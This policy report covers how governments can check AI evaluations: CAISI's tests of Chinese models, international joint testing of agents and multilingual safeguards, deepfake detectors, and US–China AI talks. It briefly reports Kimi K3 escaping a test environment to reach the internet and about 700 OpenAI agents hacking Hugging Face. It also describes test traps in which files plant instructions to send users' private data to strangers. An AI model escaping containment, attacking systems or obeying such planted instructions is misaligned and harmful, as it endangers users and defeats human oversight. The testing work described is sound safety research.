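The Chinese models' scores on public tests are the easiest results to check. CAISI describes its settings and limits in detail, and it ran many of the tests with Inspect, software that Britain's institute makes freely available. To treat the models fairly, it checked that V4 Pro was working properly by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science test, and it used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower. A government repeating the work would need expensive chips and should not expect an exact match. On the same public hacking test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% in its own assessment and 24% in the joint study two weeks later.

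Weak safeguards are also fairly easy to confirm. Any competent team can test whether a downloaded model will help with a cyberattack by writing its own requests, without access to CAISI's secret ones. In August 2026 outside researchers reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet, which fits the official finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A government can also check a model's political answers by asking about its own country's history and disputes, but it can't reproduce CAISI's scores without the same questions and talking points.

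Comparisons with American models are harder to check. For its capability tests in 2026, CAISI used versions of closed American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. An outsider testing the public versions, which keep those safeguards, would get more refusals, especially on hacking tasks, and might find a smaller gap between American and Chinese models than CAISI did, even if neither made a mistake.

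The eight-month lag is the hardest finding to verify because it depends on two non-public tests, closed American models, and task-by-task results that the reports give only as averages. A government could apply the published formula to its own tests and get its own estimate, but a different answer would not prove CAISI wrong, because the tests would differ.

Many governments don't need an estimate of how far China trails the United States, though the gap matters a great deal to those two countries. A health ministry choosing a model needs to know whether the model gives sound advice in its patients' languages. If the model is open-weight, the ministry can find out without trusting either the US or Chinese government.

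## Joint AI testing by ten governments and Kenya's part in it

A health ministry that wants to test an open-weight model in its patients' languages still needs staff, computers and a sound method. Some governments pool these through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

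The United States founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and shifted their focus to the science of measurement. The United Kingdom is coordinating the Network in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Kenya is the only African member, and neither China nor India belongs.

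Even so, the Network has tested models in Mandarin, Cantonese, Hindi and Telugu. In one exercise, Australia wrote the analysis of the Mandarin answers. In another, Canada judged Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so under that standard. The Chinese government could fairly object that such a score is weak evidence of whether a model is safe in Hong Kong.

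A sceptical government might also notice the United States' stated reasons for taking part. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI participates to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

### Three exercises

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. The United States took part in the first two but not the third. Adan and colleagues had found no later exercise by October 2026.

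| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models tested** | Meta's Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 | Four, all unnamed |
| **Languages** | 14, on one of the tests | 10 | 9 |
| **Tasks** | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a multilingual test | Over 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, plus hacking tests | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of private information, plus hacking tests |
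| **Leaders** | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| **Kenya's recorded part** | None | Marked and analysed Kiswahili answers | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and marked Kiswahili tasks, and helped analyse the hacking tests |

The first exercise showed that honest testers can easily get different results from the same test. The three leading institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics questions. Singapore scored it at 89.9%, the United Kingdom at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the teams then shared their code and logs. They traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

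On the reading test, scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, largely because the American team had put more work into its instructions to the model. These were friendly governments using public questions. If a rival government had published the lower score, the developer could easily have called it sabotage, and nobody could have shown without the code that a software problem had caused it.

In the second exercise, Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some types of harm.

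The third exercise tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how Singapore gave two agents simulated tools for jobs such as sending email or moving money. Some requests were openly malicious, and an agent passed only if it refused outright. Other requests were harmless, but the agent would meet a trap while carrying them out, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger.

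The stronger agent passed about 46% of tasks on average and the weaker one about 23%. These figures measure competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete a harmless task, as happened in about 30% of the harmless tasks in English. South Korea's team recommended reporting refusals of harmful requests separately.

The Network designed all three exercises to improve testing methods rather than to judge products. The second report names the two models but does not show which one got which score, and the third does not name its models. A ministry therefore can't use the results to choose a model, and no developer or government has had to accept an unwelcome verdict from them.

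### How well automated judges read each language

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly have a second AI model mark the answers. The Network compared these automated judges with human reviewers who knew the language.

In the second exercise, the judge disagreed with the humans in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%), followed by Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful advice. Kiswahili was at or below 5%, but Kenya's reviewers still found some basic errors, such as the judge recording no refusal for an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

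Disagreement was much higher in the third exercise, averaging about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. It was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans.

Kenya's reviewers disagreed with the two AI judges on 37.7% and 41.6% of the Kiswahili cases. The reviewers passed only about 35% of the tasks, so marking every answer as a fail would have matched their verdicts slightly more often than either AI judge did. The automated Kiswahili scores were therefore of little use in this exercise.

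Language was only part of the problem. On the fraud tasks, one judge disagreed with the Kenyans on 22% of the stronger agent's attempts and 53% of the weaker agent's. The weaker agent often asked for more information instead of refusing or complying, which made its behaviour hard to classify, and it tended to switch to English.

The rise in disagreement from the second exercise to the third is also hard to interpret. Agents' actions are more complicated to mark than chat answers. Japan's team noted that reviewers in the second exercise could see the automated verdicts, which may have drawn them towards agreement, whereas Singapore kept the verdicts separate in the third.

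The ranking of languages partly depends on how each team counted. Australia's analysis of Mandarin gives disagreement rates from 34% to 65%, which would make Mandarin worse than Kiswahili. That analysis seems to have included attempts that human reviewers marked as impossible to assess, which the headline figures exclude.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Kenya's role shows the difference between design authority and infrastructure authority. In the second exercise it had neither. Its staff used Singapore's marking guide to mark Kiswahili answers that Singapore had generated. In the third, Kenya gained some design authority by writing ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises.

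Adan and colleagues divide design authority into two levels. Kenya had content authority, the power to add tasks to a test whose rules others had set. Singapore had framework authority, the power to decide what counts as harm and how to score it. For example, participants in the third exercise were unsure whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Whoever settles that question decides whether an agent that completes the task passes or fails, no matter who added the task.

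The researchers coded what each member did in each exercise. Ten members in the first two exercises and nine in the third gave them 29 records. In the table, "support" means only translation, marking, analysis or advice, and a dash means that the report names no role for that member:

| Member | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
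| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Support | Did not take part |
| Japan | – | Led, ran models | Support |
| Australia | – | Designed new parts, ran models | Designed new parts, ran models |
| France | – | Designed new parts | Designed new parts, ran models |
| South Korea | – | Support | Designed new parts, ran models |
| European Union | – | Support | Ran models |
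| Canada | – | Support | Support |
| Kenya | – | Support | Designed new parts |

Every member that led an exercise also ran models in it. In the third exercise, four members that were not leaders designed new parts, and Kenya was the only one of the four with no record of running models.

National income can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich and had a similar role. It translated, marked and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped analyse the hacking tests, but there is no record of it running models either. Adan and colleagues warn that the documents cannot show whether either country chose its role or had no alternative. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so Kenya or Canada may have run models without it being recorded.

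The same study looked at twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025, two of which were Kenya's parts in the joint exercises. African teams that designed their own tests but ran them on others' resources were at most partly independent. One of these projects, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in six African languages. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors.

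Only two projects had both kinds of authority, and neither was large. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours on advanced chips for a study of speech recognition. A South African university team used university computers and paid cloud services to study the sentiment of tweets, without dedicated funding. Independent testing can therefore be cheap if the question is narrow, though testing a leading AI agent would cost far more.

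The researchers acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly circular, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. They also treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own money, since the donor can't withdraw it at will. Sunbird's chip time came from the Hewlett Foundation, an American donor. A government that shared the thinking behind Russia's foreign-agent law would call Sunbird dependent, however much control Sunbird had over the work.

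### The 2026 guidance on good testing

The Network's members have agreed more about methods than about who should control the tests. They completed their first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is voluntary guidance for outside evaluators. Much of it concerns transparency and reproducibility:

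- Evaluators should record the exact model version, provider, code and settings, and keep full logs of the tested model's answers and the automated judge's decisions.
- They should document each change they make while adjusting a test, including settings they tried and dropped.
- They should adjust the test on one set of questions and report results from another set that they have not looked at.
- They should check automated judges against human reviewers on a representative sample.
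- They should report the uncertainty in their results and note whether the model's safeguards were on or off.

These rules address problems from the joint exercises, such as the hidden software differences in 2024 and the unreliable Kiswahili scores in 2025. But a tester can keep a log without letting a distrustful government see it. The members' earlier consensus statement, from February 2026, went further and said that reports should allow others to replicate the results. The 2025 exercise on agents, which predates both documents, would not meet that standard because outsiders don't know which models it tested.

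Members have not agreed on how much evaluators should publish. Canada's institute argues for maximum transparency, except for dangerous material such as data on biological weapons and successful jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The exception is sensible, but it covers some of the tests that matter most to a government worried about misuse.

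The guidance is also narrow. It covers existing tests with automated scoring, but not how to build new tests, test agents or interpret results. It therefore doesn't cover Kenya's main contribution in 2025, which was new tasks for agents, or many disputes about what results mean, such as whether CAISI's score for agreement with Chinese government talking points measures censorship.

The document does not specify what evaluators with little money should do first. France's institute has suggested that they start from the decision the test will inform, ask which results would change it, and run a light test before an expensive one.

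### Does capacity-building lead to trust?

The exercises gave Kenya some capacity. Its staff co-wrote both reports and wrote the sections on Kiswahili. They practised writing tasks and analysing test records, and they caught errors that only someone who knew the language could have found. Kenya could also repeat much of the second exercise itself if it had enough computing power, because Singapore put the prompts in a public repository and anyone can download the two models. Adan and colleagues report that, on the public record, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years but no dedicated computing power.

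They propose that every participant should lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring, and get direct access to models and computing power. They also want written terms covering several years, automated judges checked in each language, and a right to publish separately and reuse the tools. Kenya's role in 2025 partly met some of these conditions and fully met none.

African researchers have asked for more than a larger role in joint tests led by others. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) call for an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum. They worry about dependence on Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba as well as American ones such as Microsoft, so better relations with Washington or London would not fully address their concerns.

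They also wrote that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya had been in the Network since 2024. One of them, Stephanie Kasaon, is also a Kenyan contributor to both exercises. The apparent contradiction may depend on what counts as an institute, since the exercise reports describe the participants as "AI Safety Institutes" and "government mandated offices". Their statement does suggest that membership alone had not given Kenya what they considered a dedicated institute.

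An African institute might not be independent of African governments. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about police facial recognition in Uganda and surveillance cameras in Zimbabwe. A national institute that reports to the government might find it easier to criticise a foreign chatbot than its own government's use of surveillance.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, doubt that lack of capacity is the underlying problem. They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and South-East Asia over ten years. They think skilled auditors will appear once somebody requires and pays for audits, and that development banks and philanthropic funders could do both. Their organisation, the Eticas Foundation, audits AI systems and would presumably benefit from such requirements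 and funding.

Some of their cases do show capable auditors who were not accepted. Eticas audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risk, and found that in practice it mostly detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the report has never been published. In India, Amnesty International tried to audit the state of Telangana's system for matching people's records, but could not get access. More training for the auditors would not have solved either problem.

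By contrast, outsiders did get an answer in Buenos Aires, where a court ordered a technical examination of the city's facial recognition system. The examination showed that officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. As in Kenya's 2017 election case, the outcome depended on the power to demand evidence.

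None of these sources offers evidence that capacity-building makes a government more willing to accept a foreign evaluator's results. Adan and colleagues studied who controlled the tests and did not measure whether anyone believed the results. The exercises were unlikely to produce such evidence because they gave no verdicts on named products. Kenya had also agreed to join before it received any help, so its cooperation doesn't show that the help created trust.

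There are still reasons to expect some effect. A government with its own testers can check a sample of a foreign evaluator's work, which is more useful to a doubter than a promise of neutrality. Its testers can also explain the result to a minister in local terms. But they may use those skills to find good reasons for rejecting the foreign result, and the public may not trust them any more than it trusts foreign ones. Tunisians, for instance, thought their own election observers were among the more biased.

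A fair test would study officials rather than institutes. Researchers could ask procurement officials in Kenya and in similar countries outside the Network to judge the same British report on a named model, and check whether the Kenyans relied on it more. Kenya is only one country, so a difference would be suggestive at best. The evidence would be stronger if the Network admitted several new members in random order and researchers compared countries already admitted with those still waiting.

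### The cost in speed and security

Shared control has drawbacks for the countries that already have the best access. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, points out that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities can help an attacker as well as a tester. Companies that now share models voluntarily might also stop if their secrets spread too widely.

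Thurnherr still supports some sharing by the two institutes, arguing that it can build trust, add capable testers and reduce duplicated work. She recommends that by default they share standards, testing software and lessons about running an institute, and that they decide case by case on detailed methods and on results for models already released. She would keep access to unreleased models and pre-release test results out of the Network, though close allies might still exchange them.

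The security argument is weak for exercises like the first two, which mostly used public questions and models that anyone could download. Letting Kenya lead a test of Kiswahili fraud on an open-weight model would reveal few secrets. The argument is much stronger for tests of whether an unreleased model can help build a biological weapon, and an excluded government has no way to check those results.

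Joint work is also slow. For the 2025 exercise, participants translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools, then marked the results by hand. The full report appeared on a public research archive in January 2026, six months after the exercise. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out about a week after the model rose in the Arena ranking, though it covered only hacking. Even so, a government that has to decide about a new model this month will get more help from a quick two-country test than from a wider joint test published after the next model is out.

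Some of that delay would occur only once, because participants can use the translated tasks, marking guides and trained reviewers again for the next model if they have the right to do so. The Network could also let members run tests in their own languages at the same time, using a method agreed beforehand, instead of sending everything through Singapore. Members would then need their own computing power, which Kenya appears to lack.

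## Deepfake detection services in elections outside the West

Joint tests like the Network's take months, but a journalist who receives a damaging recording of a candidate two days before an election needs to know within hours whether it is fake. Many newsrooms outside the West lack the tools and specialists to find out, so they turn to detection services, which often depend on foreign experts or money. Anyone who dislikes the verdict can then use that dependence to attack the service.

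### How experts check a disputed clip

Most checks include an automated detector, a model trained on real and fake examples that gives each new clip a score. The Quint, an Indian news site, reported that one commercial detector gave a supposed video of the 2026 Nepal floods a 95.9% "confidence score" for being AI-generated. The chance that the video was fake also depends on how often the detector flags real videos and how common fakes are, but readers could easily mistake the score for that chance.

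When Fact-Check Ghana tested a viral recording of John Mahama, now Ghana's president, it took the useful precaution of running the same voice detector on two of his public interviews. The detector rated one 99% authentic and the other 77%, so scores for apparently genuine recordings of the same man can differ by more than 20 points.

Other detectors compare a clip with verified recordings of the same person. They work less well for little-known people. *TRIED*, a report for the human-rights group WITNESS (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), found this in the case of a local journalist in Venezuela.

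The most helpful tools point to signs that a person can check. Pesquisa FAPESP (2026) describes how a Brazilian laboratory examined a fake video that appeared to show Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, planning to outlaw Hezbollah. The laboratory's software identified a wristwatch that changed model, unnatural facial movements and a distorted flag.

Some AI companies' tools add an invisible watermark to what they make, to show where it came from. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, used OpenAI's Verify tool to find such watermarks in two fake images of flood damage in Nepal. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* relied partly on a watermark from Google's AI. A watermark is usually stronger evidence than a detector's score, but its absence shows little, because not every generator adds one. To rely on this evidence, a government that distrusts American companies would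 have to trust their watermark checkers.

Finally, experts look beyond the file for other footage of the event, satellite images or the accounts that first posted the clip. They used such methods as well as detectors in 33% of the cases WITNESS has handled, according to its *Overview of TRIED*.

Careful services state how confident they are in the combined answer. WITNESS's experts told the British fact-checkers at Full Fact that a speech by Burkina Faso's military ruler was "almost certainly" a deepfake (*Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake*). Confirming that a recording is real is harder, because experts can point to traces of manipulation in a fake but can only report finding none in a real recording.

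### Three services and their backers

WITNESS set up the **Deepfakes Rapid Response Force** in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights workers can send in material for outside specialists to analyse, and WITNESS puts the findings into plain language. About 40 research and commercial experts took part in the pilot, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Experts donate their time and software. WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* promises "timely" analysis but gives no deadline and names no funders for the Force. WITNESS publishes only some of the cases. A suspicious government would want to know which companies had lent experts, just as it might have wanted to know who had lent the UN its inspectors in Iraq.

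The **Deepfakes Analysis Unit**, an Indian service supported by Meta, belongs to an alliance now called the Trusted Information Alliance, according to Biometric Update. Anyone can forward audio or video to its WhatsApp number, as Meta's *MCA's WhatsApp Helpline* (2024) explains. The service works in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu.

Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【Global Fact 11】歐、印對抗選舉假訊息 印度深偽項目奪創新合作獎* describes the Indian unit's process. Staff first judge whether AI might be involved. If so, they run several detectors and alert all the partner fact-checkers. If not, they still pass on anything that may be false. The unit had 11 or 12 fact-checking partners and six forensic ones, so its verdicts don't depend on a single laboratory. But Meta also owns WhatsApp and Facebook, where many of the disputed clips circulate, and a critic could ask whether the company influences the unit's priorities.

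The unit also helps fact-checkers abroad. For the Philippine group VERA Files, it used five detectors and manual analysis to show that a video of a dam collapse on the Nepal-Tibet border was AI-generated. Some other fakes blamed the 2026 floods on a Chinese-built dam, according to WITNESS's *Reality Check*. Beijing could believe an Indian verdict against such a rumour even if it suspected the unit of bias.

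Oren Etzioni, an American computer scientist, founded **TrueMedia.org** as a free-standing non-profit for the 2024 elections, with money from Camp.org, the non-profit of Uber co-founder Garrett Camp. Media organisations and the public could use its automated detectors online. TrueMedia.org analysed more than 60,000 items in less than a year, then closed the service in January 2025, according to *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). Etzioni told GeekWire that the cost of running the service had contributed to the decision.

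TrueMedia.org then published its detectors and web application for anyone to reuse, as *Open source release* (2025) announced. TrueMedia, which describes itself as non-partisan, says Georgetown University in Washington took over the project that December and offers trial access on request. A foreign election commission could run the old code without trusting either institution, but it would have to update the detectors itself.

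There seems to be no public record of a politician or government contesting a specific verdict by the Indian unit or TrueMedia.org. The best-documented dispute involves WITNESS and a Ghanaian politician.

### How accuracy falls on real material

Detectors do best on clear footage of one person talking to the camera. Social networks and messaging apps compress files as people share them, which can hide the traces that detectors use. Background music and overlapping voices cause similar problems in audio, which makes up 64% of WITNESS's cases.

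*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors lost roughly half their score on AUC, a standard measure of how well a detector tells fakes from real material. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy. The open-source detectors improved significantly after more training on this kind of material, according to anlen and Wojciak, so part of the problem is fixable.

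Other recent evidence points the same way:

- **Commercial fakes.** *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025) used nine commercial services to make over 60,000 fake images and 1,000 fake videos of faces. Its tests, which included simulated sharing on social networks, found existing detectors of limited practical use.
- **Brazil.** Researchers found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026, and detectors often missed them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026).
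- **WITNESS's cases.** Some of the most advanced detectors gave no reliable answer in 36% of cases. This isn't an error rate for ordinary clips, because journalists tend to send WITNESS the difficult ones.
- **Deliberate attacks.** After researchers made tiny changes to the brightness of real political clips, four detectors flagged nearly all of them as fake, *CivicBench* (2026) reports.

The evidence on languages and faces is weaker. In one case from Sudan, a detector could not process the local language. In another from Ghana, darker skin and heavy compression hindered the analysis of a politician's video. WITNESS's experts noticed that the data behind popular detectors consisted largely of white faces, and that detectors were more likely to label other faces as fake. These accounts are plausible, especially given how badly AI judges marked Kiswahili answers in the Network's tests. But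 they are individual cases and observations that don't show how much the error rate rises for any language or skin tone.

Clips with no people in them can also be hard to check. Forensic teams examining an AI-manipulated video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison in 2025 found that many of the most advanced detectors rely on people being in the picture, according to Tech Policy Press.

### What a flag proves

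Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that people dispute 1,000 clips during a campaign and 50 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real clips would flag 45 fake clips and 95 real ones, so about 68% of its flags would be wrong. If false alarms doubled on local material, it would flag 190 real clips, and about 81% of its flags would be wrong.

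| | False alarms on 10% of real clips | False alarms on 20% of real clips |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips flagged (of 50) | 45 | 45 |
| Real clips flagged (of 950) | 95 | 190 |
| All clips flagged | 140 | 235 |
| Share of flagged clips that are fake | 32% | 19% |

If a foreign service used this detector to accuse a government's supporters of spreading 140 fakes, it would be wrong about 95 of the clips. The government would need to prove only a few of those 95 real, perhaps by producing the people who filmed them, to discredit the service on the other 45 as well. If false alarms had doubled without anyone measuring the increase, more than four in five accusations would be wrong.

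The result depends heavily on how many of the clips are fake. If 500 of the 1,000 were fake, 90% of the flagged clips would be fake at the lower false-alarm rate and 82% at the higher one. Services that receive only suspicious clips may be closer to this case, but an accused government could reasonably ask for evidence of that.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the original example, if two equally good detectors make their errors independently, 81% of the clips that both flag are fake, or 52% at the higher false-alarm rate. If both were trained on the same faces and always make the same mistakes, the share stays at 32%, or 19% at the higher rate. The agreement of five detectors on the dam video is therefore weaker evidence if they had similar training, which is one reason the manual analysis mattered.

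A correct flag shows that AI made a clip, but it doesn't show that a government, or anyone else in particular, was behind it. It also doesn't show that the clip's message is false. As anlen and Wojciak point out, a video may have an AI voice-over and accurate content.

### What TRIED asks of detectors

WITNESS wrote its TRIED benchmark in response to problems like these. It asks developers to:

- test their tools on compressed, noisy material of the kind people really share
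- explain results and limits without labels such as "real" or "fake"
- make tools affordable and usable by people without technical skills
- train and test on varied languages, faces and settings, with outside testers from different regions
- update tools regularly and withdraw outdated ones
- treat a detector's result as one piece of evidence among several

A checklist turns these requests into a score out of 177. Developers score their own tools, with three points for each "yes", two for a justified "to do" and one for a justified "no". Scores above 143 count as "truly effective". The scoring is generous, because a developer that met none of the criteria but justified a plan for each would score 118, or "moderately effective".

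TRIED also sets no minimum accuracy or limit on false alarms. A good score would show a sceptical government that a developer had considered the right questions, but not how often its tool would flag genuine content as fake.

The report recommends publishing only general information about how detectors work, since forgers could use source code or detailed training data to evade them. TrueMedia.org, by contrast, released its code. A false-alarm rate measured on local recordings would be more useful to most governments than source code, and would give forgers much less help.

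### Real recordings dismissed as fake

During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, a video showed Matthew Opoku Prempeh, the governing party's vice-presidential candidate, promising small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. The promise caused an uproar because illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers. According to MyJoyOnline, his spokesman said the clip was doctored and the full 20-minute video did not contain the quotation.

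According to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025), the broadcaster GHOne next asked two sign-language experts to read the on-stage interpreter's gestures, but they disagreed. Journalists also found several versions of the video, filmed from different angles, with the same words in each. They then sent the footage to WITNESS.

Four expert teams, only two of which used detectors, found no evidence of AI manipulation. All four argued that AI could not yet fake a whole body from several angles with the lips, sound and hands perfectly in sync. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but is getting weaker as video generators improve. Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* makes a similar point about other traditional checks.

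The campaign had said "doctored", which could also mean ordinary editing, so a finding of no AI manipulation doesn't fully answer the claim. The matching footage from other angles is better evidence against it, because somebody would have had to edit every version in the same way.

Agunwa and Cobbinah call the campaign's silence after the verdict "telling". The campaign may have accepted that the video was real or decided that arguing would prolong the coverage. Agunwa works for WITNESS, so this is partly the service's own account of its success.

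False claims of fakery made up a third of the cases that reached the Force in 2024, so a detection service has to be able to clear real recordings as well as expose fake ones. The share of all politicians' denials that are false may differ, since WITNESS sees only the cases that journalists can't settle themselves.

Poor detectors can make such denials more believable. Online tools wrongly flagged a video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar, as fake. In Mexico, journalists ran an original photograph and a deepfake through several public detectors. The detectors gave conflicting results, and one labelled the original as manipulated. A politician could cite whichever result suited him, as governments did with the rival observers in Azerbaijan.

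Ghanaian politicians and their supporters also copied the fact-checkers' methods. Newsrooms had begun stamping "FAKE NEWS" on forged news graphics, and party supporters put the same stamp on accurate reports they disliked. GHOne responded by adding recordings of politicians' own words to its graphics, so that people could listen for themselves.

### What might make verdicts more acceptable

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of the proposed remedies makes politicians, officials or voters more willing to accept detection verdicts, so the only evidence available is anecdotal.

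Several independent opinions may have helped in Ghana, where four teams agreed and the campaign said no more, but nobody knows whether one team would have had the same effect. Separate opinions can also reveal doubt. WITNESS's experts, for example, sometimes get conflicting results on poor recordings. Reporting such disagreement may make a service look less decisive, but it gives an accused government less reason to suspect that someone decided the verdict in advance.

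Local experts have a clearer practical advantage. The Ghana Fact-checking Coalition compared a viral recording of the presidential candidate Mahamudu Bawumia with five of his speeches and noticed that the accent was too polished, according to Dubawa's *Did Bawumia call Ghanaians gullible and promise to deceive them*. A foreign laboratory might have missed that. In September 2026, WITNESS started its first regional force, in Brazil, with local fact-checkers and forensic experts. It is too early to know whether Brazilian politicians will trust it more than a foreign service. Local experts may not look neutral either, as was the case with Tunisia's own election observers.

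Logically, published error rates should matter most to a detection service's credibility, because without them nobody can work out what share of its accusations are false. But there is no documented dispute in which a politician accepted a verdict because of a published error rate.

Detection services could get better evidence by asking the main parties, before a campaign begins, to agree on which laboratories will check disputed clips and what error rates are acceptable. A candidate who later rejected an unwelcome result would have to explain what had changed. A governing party might agree only to laboratories it expected to be friendly, so an election commission would need some way to add others.

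## Plans for the United States and China to check each other's AI

The United States and China could agree in advance on who will check disputed AI models, but so far they have publicly agreed only to hold talks and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither has offered to let the other test its unreleased models or inspect its companies. Most of the evidence on their positions comes from official statements, which don't show whom either government would really trust.

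### What the two governments have agreed

At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue. China announced the dialogue as a result of the summit, but the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that officials held a first AI session during trade talks in September.

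Later that month, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods could improve each side's tests, but it would not let either side check the other's results.

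Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House did not explain which incidents would qualify for the incident channel. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and neither government has said whether a similar attack would now require an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

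Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the channel could work without much trust because both countries face the same dangers. He told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that named contacts and agreed categories of incident would help each side establish the facts early in a crisis. Lim and Kok also recall a bad precedent from 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

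Even if someone answers, the receiving government has to decide whether to believe the alert. It also can't tell whether silence means nothing has happened. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a Chinese state media commentary account, suggested stricter rules for the November talks, specifying what each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it fails to. It also proposed a shared definition of a major risk and a say for more countries.

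### Did the November round take place?

By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round had taken place. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 10 November that officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). On 24 November, Abiri argued in a Caixin opinion article that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a model (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). A caption in the article still described the round as scheduled for November.

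Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not describe any way for either country to check that the other was keeping this promise. A military could easily claim that a person had approved an attack, and an outsider would struggle to show that the person had only pressed a button.

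Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Both governments say they want their overall relationship to be based on reciprocity, but they have not said what reciprocity would mean for AI testing.

### Three approaches to verification

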